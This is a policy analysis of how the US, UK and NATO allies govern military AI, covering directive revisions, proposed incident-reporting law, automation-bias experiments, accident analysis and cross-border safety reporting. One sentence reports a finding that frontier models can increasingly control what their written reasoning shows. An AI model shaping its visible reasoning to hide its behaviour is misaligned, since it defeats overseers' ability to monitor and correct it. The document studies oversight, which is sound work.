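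Directive 3000.09 is under revision again, after a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported a presidential order on 8 June. If that order is the same memorandum, the deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

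In May 2026, a House subcommittee added section 1513 to its part of the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to revise the directive and related policies. The most important change would be to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. The present directive concerns weapons, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside it, however closely operators follow its advice.

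Section 1513 lists eight elements that the new policies must contain, including categories of system, requirements for intervention and override, auditability, training that matches the risk, and regular re-evaluation. The Pentagon would set nearly all the thresholds. For instance, the override requirements must be "realistic and combat-effective", which evaluators cannot test until someone defines it. The committee's summary also mentions rules for "rapid revalidation" of systems, but the bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after a material change to software, models or data. The final policy could therefore speed up the fielding of changed models without speeding up the checks on them, which are harder to do quickly.

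The section would require the Pentagon to tell Congress twice a year, through 2032, which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. It does not mention allies, but those that run the same products would want to see the reports.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June. Its version would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, switch to manual control as a fail-safe, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Much of this comes from a U.S. Senate bill (2026) by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would sort systems by the level of human judgement they need. The bill would also require that operators can detect unintended behaviour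 and deactivate a system that shows it, in words very close to NATO's principle of governability. The allies already share much of their vocabulary, but they have not agreed on how quickly an operator must be able to act or how reliably the override must work.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the Senate's text of the defence bill but found that the House had failed to strengthen human oversight of these weapons. The scholar Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that putting the directive into law was necessary but not enough, and that making oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial" required more specific rules. Neither version was law on 8 December 2026, when the House and Senate each released a new text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences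 Remain* (2026) reported that the two texts still differed, so the provisions could still change or disappear.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part, which contains the mandatory rules, in November 2024. It covers AI in general, throughout its life, so it applies to a program that recommends targets as well as to a weapon. It also requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Ministry staff and the armed forces must follow it, as must suppliers through their contracts, but it is an internal policy rather than an act of Parliament. Until the Americans revise their directive, the two countries can use the same targeting software under different kinds of rules.

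### How people respond to a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, has also studied automation bias. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), he and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

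In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This does not prove that a short introductory course is worse than none, because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, and the knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways. The result is still a good reason to test operators after a course instead of assuming that it made them more careful.

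Participants also relied more on advisers that the researchers had described as thoroughly tested. Even an accurate certificate, under NATO's scheme or any other, may therefore lead operators to check the software less. If the certificate covers only daylight images, they may trust the software at night as well, so the certificate's limits should appear on the operator's screen.

The participants were members of the public who faced no danger and had no commanding officer. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas operators of a real system often see the machine's label first, which may affect what they notice in the picture. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves first. With 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance on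 wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an army that chose its software based on operators' preferences might pick a less effective design.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments used military staff. In the second, in 2025, battle managers and software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force reported that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, with about the same error rate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

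That comes to about 300 options per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them all, so in practice the software has to rank them, and the officer sees only the top few. This makes the ranking the part of the system that most needs testing.

In September 2025, Breaking Defense reported a less favorable account from Major General Robert Claude. He said an algorithm had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the algorithm's plans were workable, and some had subtle faults, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. This may not contradict the Air Force's figures, since people make mistakes too. But a plan with the wrong sensor looks like a good plan, so an operator has to know about sensors and weather to reject it.

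The results of the third experiment were more favourable to the machines. The Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, against 48 per cent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. The human score is also surprisingly low for trained staff, and may reflect unfamiliar tasks or strict marking. Even at 97 per cent, about nine in every 300 options would not work. People writing a standard for human–machine teaming most need to know how often operators caught such options, but the published figures do not show this.

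Civilian research suggests that putting a person in charge of a good machine does not always improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent, apparently because people who were good at the task knew when to overrule the AI.

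Allied militaries should therefore test the operators alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the two together do worse than the AI alone, the operators may be overruling it when it is right. If they do worse than the operators alone, the operators may be trusting the AI too much. Less is public about how well soldiers work with language models. The 2025 Crossed Swords exercise, for instance, reported no error rate.

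### One targeting aid, two rules

Two allies might use the same targeting aid under different rules. One requires an independent second source, such as a report from a patrol, before anyone may approve a target. The other requires only that an operator look at the recommendation and click to confirm it. Three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 with a requirement similar to the two-source rule. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, except in missile defence, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* would also require procedures to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending such a use of force.

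Suppose the aid recommends 1,000 targets to each ally, 900 of them real and 100 of them mistakes. The second source confirms 90 per cent of the real targets and 10 per cent of the mistakes. The operators who only click accept 99 per cent of the real targets and, because they tend to trust the machine, 80 per cent of the mistakes.

| | Two-source ally | One-click ally |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets approved | 810 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
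| Mistakes approved | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Mistakes as a share of approvals | 1.2% | 8.2% |

If the two-source ally reports that 1.2 per cent of approved targets were wrong, the one-click ally may attribute that rate to the software and adopt the software with confidence. It would then approve eight times as many mistakes as the two-source ally. The one-click ally's report could also mislead. It would show strikes on 99 per cent of real targets, compared with 90 per cent for the two-source ally, which might wrongly conclude that its own copy was faulty. The difference comes from patrols that could not confirm a target, perhaps because it had moved before they arrived.

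Incident reports are even easier to misread. When the second source contradicts a label, the two-source ally may record a near miss and note that the safeguard worked. The one-click ally has no such safeguard, so the same wrong label would probably have led it to strike a civilian lorry. If the one-click ally does hit a lorry, its investigators may find that the operator clicked after three seconds and blame carelessness. The two-source ally might then file the report as the other ally's training problem, although it also uses the model that produced the wrong label.

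Now suppose an update makes the aid worse, so that 200 of every 1,000 recommendations are mistakes. The one-click ally approves 160 of them instead of 80, and would probably notice. The two-source ally approves 20 instead of 10, which in a small test could be mistaken for chance. But it catches 180 mistakes with its second source, up from 90. The earliest warning is therefore in the two-source ally's rejected targets, which a force that counts only wrongful strikes would never share.

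The second source also has to be independent. An analyst who looked at the same image, or another country's model trained on the same data, will tend to repeat the error. If the second source confirms 60 per cent of the mistakes instead of 10 per cent, the two-source ally approves 60 of them, and 6.9 per cent of its approvals are wrong, even though it still formally follows the stricter rule. The bill's requirement for a non-AI source would rule out a second model, but perhaps not an analyst who had already seen the machine's label.

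Both allies could avoid most of this confusion by reporting the aid's recommendations separately from what people did with them. The aid was wrong 10 per cent of the time for both, and other users of the software need that figure. The number of those errors that each procedure stopped is useful to any ally thinking of changing its rules.

### Common rules or national ones

The case for a common standard is strongest in a multinational headquarters, where an officer may take over a shift from a colleague of another nationality. If one of them uses "confirmed" to mean that two sources agree and the other uses it to mean that someone clicked a button, the incoming officer may order a strike on evidence that the two countries' rules would treat differently. Common rules would also make it easier for allies to pool their trials, and would let a supplier build one set of screens and logs for all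 its customers.

Governments have serious reasons to keep their own rules, though, and some are legal. Britain and most other NATO members have ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified it, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Doctrine and geography matter too. A country that Russian missiles could reach within minutes may accept a faster and less careful air defence procedure than one an ocean away, and it would be hard to call either choice wrong.

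A common rule would also have to be acceptable to the least willing member. For NATO's 32 countries, that might well be the confirming click, since all of them could meet it. The two-source ally could keep its stricter practice, but suppliers would have less reason to build software that supports it, and its treasury might question paying for patrols that the alliance did not require. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) warns that oversight becomes a formality when operators defer to the AI. NATO could end up approving that kind of oversight if it adopted a weak common standard.

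The 32 allies could agree on what to measure and log, and let each country set its own thresholds. That would make their evidence comparable without requiring any parliament to change its law. It would also be easier to negotiate than a common threshold, because a government gives up less by recording how long its operators had to decide than by guaranteeing them at least a minute.

Allies could handle the thresholds with graded levels like those in STANAG 4586. Each ally could declare what it allows an AI recommendation to do: prompt an analyst to look, serve as one of two sources for a strike, or suffice for a strike once an operator has confirmed it. Before passing a target to a partner, a commander would then know how much checking the partner would do. This resembles Oktenli's proposal that states declare their thresholds for lethal force before fielding a shared system. An army may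 declare that it requires two sources but accept one when it is busy, so partners could verify a declaration only if the logs recorded what the second source was and when it arrived.

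## Defining, recording and investigating an AI incident

Two allies can compare their logs only if both record the same kinds of event. The most detailed public text on which events a military should record comes from the United States. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents today.

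### The American proposal

Section 1501 counts an event as an incident if an AI system does any of the following:

1. It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
2. It operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails.
3. It materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or in a realistic test.
4. It operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

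The third part also covers testing, so if a robotic vehicle failed its mission under jamming in an American trial like TORVICE, that could be an incident. The fourth part includes near misses.

Section 1501 defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system or a related component. It must be able to materially affect mission performance, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk, or lead to unauthorised or unintended behaviour. The word "materially" applies only to mission performance. Language models behave in unintended ways every day, so on a literal reading staff would have a great deal to report. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users reported one wrong answer a week, the Pentagon would receive more than two million reports a month.

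The defense secretary would choose an official to receive the reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. The official would coordinate department and programme responses, which might include repairs, retests or limits on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written corrective action plan, and somebody would have to confirm that its measures were in place before the system continued in use.

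Section 1501 gives no criteria for choosing between the levels. A department-wide label appears to keep the system out of use until the validation is done, so if commanders depend on the system in a war, they will press the official to choose a lower level. The validation is also fairly weak, since it has to show that the measures are in place but not that they work.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone", though Wiley thinks this may protect contractors less than they hope. A sergeant who reported approving a strike based on a wrong label could apparently still be punished for the approval, whereas some aviation schemes offer more protection.

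The Pentagon would report to Congress every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, trends, and corrective actions. These reports would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, so allies could read at least part of them. But the section does not require the Pentagon to report how many hours its systems were in use, and without that figure nobody could tell whether 50 incidents in a year was a good or bad result.

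Section 1501 does not provide for sharing reports with allies. It calls for the "dissemination of lessons learned, as appropriate", which might allow an official to warn an ally but does not require it. The protected process also excludes foreign officers. For example, the Canadian major who led the multinational cell in the Nevada experiment would not have been covered.

The bill that the House Armed Services Committee sent to the full House on 15 June still contains the proposal, as section 1502, and adds two kinds of incident. One is a system's failure to respond when an operator orders it to disengage, which evaluators can easily test. The other is operation that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy", which is vague because the bill does not specify whose concerns count.

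According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its defence bill by October. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had not become law by 8 December, so the incident programme is still a proposal.

### Four hard cases

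Suppose recognition software correctly flags an approaching drone, but the operator takes it for a bird and dismisses the alert. The drone then hits a fuel depot. Every part of the definition starts with something the AI system does, and here the system correctly flagged the drone, so the event is probably not an incident. Yet under the June bill, the programme is also meant to find failures that arise from human–machine teaming. The operator may have dismissed the alert because the software had raised 30 false alarms that night. Those false alarms could count as a vulnerability, but investigators will find them only if there is an inquiry. The bill could close this gap by also covering events in which a person wrongly accepts or rejects an AI system's output.

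A slow decline in accuracy is hard to report because there may be no single event. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's labels are correct at first, and that share falls by a quarter of a percentage point each week as the enemy changes its vehicles and the leaves fall. After 40 weeks, 85 per cent are correct and the model makes three times as many mistakes. A unit that checks 200 labels a week is unlikely to notice the weekly decline, because chance alone typically moves its measured accuracy by about 1.5 points. The unit needs to compare each month's results with the model's accuracy when the military accepted it, and file a report once the gap passes a fixed limit. Section 1501 covers "material" degradation but leaves others to set that limit.

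A successful enemy deception fits the definitions better. If printed netting hides rocket launchers from the software, the model's performance has degraded and the enemy has exploited a weakness, so the event is both an incident and evidence of a vulnerability. The unit may still record it only as enemy action, and then the model's other users will not hear of it. A report should also state whether trained analysts missed the launchers in the same images. If they did, retraining the model may not help much, but allies would still want to know about the netting.

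A strike based on bad data can still be lawful, because the law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. For example, a commander could lawfully strike a building that a targeting database lists as a barracks, even though it became a clinic a month earlier. A legal inquiry might end there, without anyone correcting the database. The strike should count as an incident because it caused unintended harm, but someone could object that the database caused the harm and the AI system only read it. They could also object that the harm doesn't qualify, since, as Wiley points out, the proposal does not define "harms". The vulnerability definition is more useful here because it extends to related components such as a database.

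The June bill would also require the annual report to describe each incident that kills or injures an American service member, including its cause and any corrective action. It does not require this for incidents that harm only civilians or allied troops. If such a law had been in force in 2003 and had covered Patriot, the Pentagon would have had to describe the incident that killed the American pilot of the F/A-18, but not the one that killed the Tornado's two British airmen.

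### The contractors' objection

Wiley, which advises government contractors, calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that the programme could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Contractors would have to track many more kinds of problem than cyber incidents, and it is unclear who would be obliged to report. They might also hesitate to show the government unfinished models, because officials could have to report every weakness they saw. That would be a loss, because a model is cheaper to fix during development than once it is in service.

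The objection is strong for unfinished models, which are expected to have faults. The Pentagon could address it by letting developers keep a private list of faults until a model enters formal testing or reaches its first real user. The objection is weaker for models in service. In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where a supplier may see little of how its product performs. Through a reporting programme, the supplier could learn of faults it would otherwise miss. The Pentagon is also a large customer and can make access to a model a condition of sale.

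Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when they discovered that the issue was material. A company could therefore delay the start of the seven days by being slow to assess a problem. Delay is even easier under Section 1501, which calls only for "prompt" reporting.

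### What to record, and how quickly it disappears

Investigators need enough information to reconstruct what the system did and what its operators saw. They also need to know how often the system worked properly.

| Record | What it should contain | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | The exact model, its settings and instructions, and the databases it used | An update overwrites the old version |
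| Inputs | The original images, signals or text, with times | The system saves only a compressed clip |
| Outputs | Every label, score and option, including those nobody chose | The software saves only its top recommendation |
| Operator actions | What was on the screen, for how long, and what the operator did | Nobody records the screen, and memories fade |
| Environment | Light, weather, jamming, network delays and the operator's other tasks | The details sit in other units' logs, with clocks that disagree |
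| Exposure hours | Total hours of use, including uneventful ones | Nobody counts them |

To compare incident counts, allies need to know how many hours each military's AI systems were in use. An army with three incidents in 1,000 hours has ten times the incident rate of one with nine incidents in 30,000 hours.

Unlike Patriot's software, a trained model has no written criteria to inspect, so investigators need the model file itself, which may be gone within a day. AUKUS teams have retrained models while drones were in the air, so several versions might fly in one afternoon, and the date alone would not identify the one that failed. Software can attach a digital fingerprint to each output, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file does. Somebody also has to keep a copy of the file. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the military has to ask the supplier to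 preserve it, and waiting 72 hours may be too long.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so investigators may fail to reproduce an error and wrongly conclude that the operator imagined it. The system should therefore save the full exchange and the settings that control randomness. The model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of why it failed. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

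Drones often cannot send all their evidence home. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, which would take 50 hours to send over a radio link that carries 0.1 megabits per second. The original video therefore stays on the drone and is lost if an enemy shoots the drone down. One compromise is to always keep the last ten minutes in memory, about 375 megabytes, and save them whenever an operator overrides the software or something goes wrong. The drone could also send the labels and times before the flight ends, since they take up far less space.

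Knowing who authorised an action is also important. The House Armed Services Committee's June bill included a pilot programme on technology for authenticating human authorisations and attributing them to the right person. The December bill's research provisions do not list the pilot, though Congress may have moved it elsewhere.

### Finding the causes

Suppose a multinational brigade flies drones with recognition software. At dusk, the software labels an ally's bridge-laying vehicle as an enemy rocket launcher. The operator confirms the label after eight seconds, and an artillery battery destroys the vehicle. Its crew left ten minutes earlier, so nobody is hurt.

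The simplest explanation is a chain of causes, in which the software mislabelled the vehicle, the operator confirmed the label, and the battery fired. Preventing any one of these would have saved the vehicle. Investigators who stop at this explanation will probably recommend adding bridge-layers to the training data and telling operators to be more careful. Both recommendations are sensible, but the next mistake may involve a different vehicle and an equally careful operator with too little time.

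Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In STAMP, people, organisations and machines are supposed to control a system so that it stays within safe limits, and an accident happens when their combined control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, such as an operator's belief about where friendly vehicles are. If feedback is late or missing, that picture becomes inaccurate, and an action that seems sensible can be dangerous.

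CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this idea in five steps to an accident that has already happened. In the first, investigators define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that should have prevented it. Here the loss is an allied vehicle, and the hazard is firing at a vehicle that nobody has checked against friendly positions. The constraint is that no battery may fire until somebody has made that check. The investigators also list the events in order and the questions these raise, without yet naming a cause.

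The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. In this case the supplier's engineers control the model, a test centre decides whether to release it, and the brigade's staff set the pace of work. The operator decides whether a target goes to the battery. A liaison cell, which passes information between the allies, supplies friendly positions. Labels that operators reject should go back to the engineers as feedback.

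In the third step, the investigators take each controller in turn and ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense at the time. The purpose is to avoid judging people by facts that they learned only afterwards. The answers might look like this:

| Controller | What happened | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineers | Retrained the model three days earlier to recognise a new launcher | An ally urgently needed it, and they had received no reports of errors at dusk |
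| Test centre | Released the new version after testing it on daylight images | It had few dusk images, and nobody had mentioned dusk flights |
| Recognition software | Labelled the bridge-layer a launcher, with 92 per cent confidence | Its training data had no bridge-layers in low light |
| Brigade staff | Raised the flow of recommendations from 20 to 80 an hour | The release note promised better detection of launchers |
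| Liaison cell | Sent the ally's vehicle positions 20 minutes late | Secrecy rules required a person to review each message |
| Operator | Confirmed the label in eight seconds | The map showed no friendly vehicle there, and 14 other recommendations were waiting |

The fourth step is to look for problems in the structure as a whole. The brigade's staff thought the test centre had covered dusk in its tests, while the centre's staff thought the drones would fly by day. Two other operators had rejected similar labels that week, but the software did not send their rejections to anyone. The brigade had also become less safe over time. Late positions did little harm at 20 recommendations an hour, because an operator could radio the liaison cell to ask about a vehicle, but at 80 an hour nobody had time to do so.

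The fifth step is to recommend changes, stating who is responsible for each and how to check that it works. The brigade might stop targets from going to the battery when the data on friendly positions is more than five minutes old. The supplier might send rejected labels to its engineers every day, and the test centre might use the operator's screen to show which lighting conditions it has tested.

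Even an ally with a different supplier could use the findings about late positions and the missing dusk test to check its own brigades. The RAF board's account of the Tornado shootdown, which identified eight factors, was closer to a CAST analysis than Central Command's public account was.

CAST takes longer than tracing a chain of events and requires access to many people. In this example they work for several governments and a company, any of which might refuse an interview. CAST also does not measure how much each factor contributed, and two teams could draw different diagrams of the same accident. Commanders may complain that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has to act, which is one reason to make a named person responsible for each recommendation. Tracing a chain of events is still useful in the first days, when other users need a quick warning and nobody has had time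 to interview the engineers.

### What pooling reports gains

A failure can look like bad luck until a second, similar one suggests a common cause, so it matters how soon anyone sees both. Suppose a system fails on average once in every 10,000 hours of use, and each nation uses it for 2,000 hours a month. The expected number of failures is then 0.2 a month for one nation and 1 a month for five nations combined.

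If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−μ</sup>, and the chance of seeing exactly one is μe<sup>−μ</sup>. The chance of seeing at least two is therefore 1 − e<sup>−μ</sup>(1 + μ).

| | One nation | Five nations together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a month | 18% | 63% |
| Chance of at least two failures in a month | Under 2% | 26% |
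| Average wait for the second failure | 10 months | 2 months |

If each of the five nations has to see two failures of its own before it recognises the problem, they will suffer ten failures in total. If they share every report immediately, they can recognise it after two. They will still have about one more failure a month until the system is repaired, unless they stop using it.

These figures assume that the nations have similar systems and use them in similar ways. If only two of the five run the same version, their chance of seeing at least two failures in a month falls from 26 per cent to 6 per cent. If all five run the same version but report only half of their failures, the chance of at least two reports in a month is only 9 per cent.

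Pooling data from different kinds of use can also hide a problem. If the system fails only at night and only one of the five nations flies it then, that nation might have one failure in its 2,000 hours each month while the other four have none in their combined 8,000. The pooled rate is still one failure in 10,000 hours, but that is only a fifth of the rate for the nation that flies at night. The allies would see the pattern only if their records included the time of day.

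### When an incident should cross a border

Proposals for civil AI include international escalation criteria for deciding when a country should raise an incident with other governments, but these proposals exclude military AI. The European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

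Allied militaries would therefore have to write their own criteria. None of the three levels in section 1501 extends beyond the Pentagon, but allies could add a fourth for incidents that concern another nation. An incident might qualify if an ally runs the same version of the system, or if the failure could injure an ally's people. The destruction of the bridge-layer would qualify on the day it happened, before anyone knew why the software had mislabelled the vehicle.

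## How safety information passes between allied militaries

Every ally that runs the same recognition software should receive a warning about the destruction of the bridge-laying vehicle. Suppose that the drone's operators were British, the vehicle was German and an American company made the software. Poland uses the same version, so the British brigade's report has to reach the Polish programme office, which manages the software and can restrict its use. The report needs only a few essential facts, but several groups may have reasons to delay or stop it.

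### From a British brigade to a Polish programme office

The brigade's full report is secret from the start, because it contains drone video, the time and place of the flight and the position of an artillery battery. An officer marks it to show its releasability, meaning which nations, if any, may receive it. "UK EYES ONLY" restricts a document to British staff, while an American "REL TO" marking lists the countries that may read it. An officer in doubt has good reason to choose the narrower marking, since a leak is more likely to end a career than an unsent warning is. Widening the marking later takes a second decision, often by somebody far from the brigade.

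Britain also doesn't own everything in the report. The map of friendly vehicles came from the German liaison cell, and the description of the launcher the software was looking for may have come from American intelligence. By convention, a country that receives information needs the consent of the country that produced it before passing it to a third, so Britain must ask Berlin and Washington or cut their material out. If it cuts out the German map, Polish engineers will not learn that the vehicle positions arrived 20 minutes late, which was a large part of the explanation.

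Export control is a separate obstacle. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover many military products and technical information about them, and still apply after the information has left America. Britain might need American permission to send Poland its own analysis of how the model handles infrared images. Since September 2024, an exemption for the AUKUS partners has let approved organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States exchange many controlled items and much technical information without individual licences. Australia and Britain have eased their own controls too. The exemption excludes some technologies and does not cover Poland. British engineers might therefore be able to send their analysis to an approved Australian office within days, but have to wait for a licence to send it to a Polish office with the same faulty software.

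The supplier may also object. Software contracts often restrict what a customer may disclose about how a product works, and the error rates could help a rival bidding for the next Polish contract. Lawyers will want to know who could use the report in court. In their 1951 status of forces agreement, NATO members waived most claims against one another for damage to military property, so Germany is unlikely to sue Britain over the vehicle. But somebody might still bring a claim against the supplier, and the operator could face a disciplinary hearing.

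Many militaries run a safety investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent a recurrence, separately from any inquiry into blame. Investigators promise witnesses that their statements will stay within the safety investigation. People speak more freely as a result, but the promise also makes the most useful parts of the report the hardest to share. *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners*, a paper from the US Navy's Naval Safety Command, says that American policy is not to give such privileged information to foreign countries without very stringent agreements.

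Even when the rules allow the brigade to send a report, it may not want to. Its commander would be telling two allies that British forces destroyed a friendly vehicle after an operator had looked at it for eight seconds. *NATO's Lessons in Crisis*, a book based on interviews and an experiment with 120 senior NATO officials, argues that formal learning systems in international organisations often discourage people from reporting errors. Officials share what they know through personal networks instead. Calling a friend in Warsaw is quick, but it helps only the countries where the caller has a friend, and the knowledge may be lost when either of them changes jobs.

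Each review adds delay and another chance of refusal. A report might need to pass six reviews, for secrecy, originators' consent, export control, the supplier's rights, liability and the commander's own approval. If each review independently passes 80 per cent of reports, only about 26 per cent pass all six. If each takes five working days and they happen one after another, approved reports take six weeks. Doing the reviews at the same time would cut that to one week without relaxing anybody's standards.

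### Sending less than the full report

The brigade could write a sanitised summary alongside the full report, stating that version 4.2 of the software labelled a bridge-layer as a rocket launcher at dusk, with 92 per cent confidence, and advising users to check such labels against friendly positions. The summary would leave out the unit, the place, the video and the German data. Most of the reviewers would then have little to object to, and Poland could act on the summary the same evening.

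Polish engineers could not tell from the summary whether the light, the camera or the angle caused the error, so they might restrict the software too much or too little. A security officer might remove the cause without realising it, by deleting "at dusk" as a needless clue to when the brigade flies.

Allies can avoid some of these decisions by agreeing in advance on what to release. They might agree that the product, version, type of error, light and weather conditions, and any interim advice can always go to other users within 24 hours, however secret the rest of the report is. The supplier could accept the same list in its contracts, and Washington could license it once for all users. This would work best for failures that somebody foresaw when writing the list. A new kind of failure might not fit the headings and would then go back to the slow route.

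Test cases are often more useful to an ally than an explanation. Britain could photograph one of its own bridge-layers at dusk on a training area and send the pictures to Poland, which would run them through its own copy of the software. Neither country would have to show the other its model, training data or combat video. If the Polish copy mislabels 20 per cent of such pictures, a set of 10 would fail to reveal the fault about 11 per cent of the time, and a set of 20 about 1 per cent of the time. The pictures also have to differ from one another.

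Sharing test cases is risky when the failure comes from an enemy's trick. If printed netting fools the software, a picture of a vehicle under it shows anyone who obtains the picture what netting to print. The military that owns such pictures could instead keep them and invite allies to bring their models for testing.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

On 12 March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian combat data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The data include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Citing the ministry, Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training* that the cabinet had adopted a resolution to set up this cooperation between the state, Ukrainian companies and foreign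 partners.

Ukraine gives partners controlled access to its battlefield data rather than a copy of the database. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains that companies can use data that suit their needs, while the government keeps the whole. Britain became the first foreign partner under an agreement of 24 August 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, describes material from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A month later the platform, Avengers AI Labs, opened to British companies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reported that up to 12 British companies may train models there on some five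 million frames, which stay inside the protected system.

Ukraine is sharing data under pressure. It wants better autonomous drones soon and, as Reuters noted, needs to keep its allies' interest and funding in the fifth year of full-scale war. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that the terms give Kyiv leverage. A single centre in the defence ministry controls access and can withdraw it, and a partner that leaves also stops receiving new data. They admire this as bargaining, but it would be a serious weakness in a channel for safety warnings, because one government could cut off the others during a dispute.

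The public accounts describe data for training and testing models, but none mentions an exchange of reports about AI failures. Allies could still use the same method to look for failures. A British company could run its model on Ukrainian pictures of vehicles in snow and take home only the score and a description of the errors. This would not fully protect either side, because a trained model can retain traces of its training data and the host may learn how well the visitor's model performs. But allies could test models on pictures that no peacetime training area can supply, without the owner giving the pictures away.

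### The munitions safety centre

Allied militaries have shared information for more than 35 years about munitions that burn or explode when they should not. The Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center (MSIAC), at NATO headquarters in Brussels, works on this problem. MSIAC's *Reflection on 25 Years Supporting the Munition Safety Community* traces the center's origins to accidents in the 1960s and 1970s, particularly those aboard the American aircraft carriers Forrestal and Enterprise. These accidents led several countries to look for "insensitive" munitions, which are meant to withstand fire, bullets and nearby explosions.

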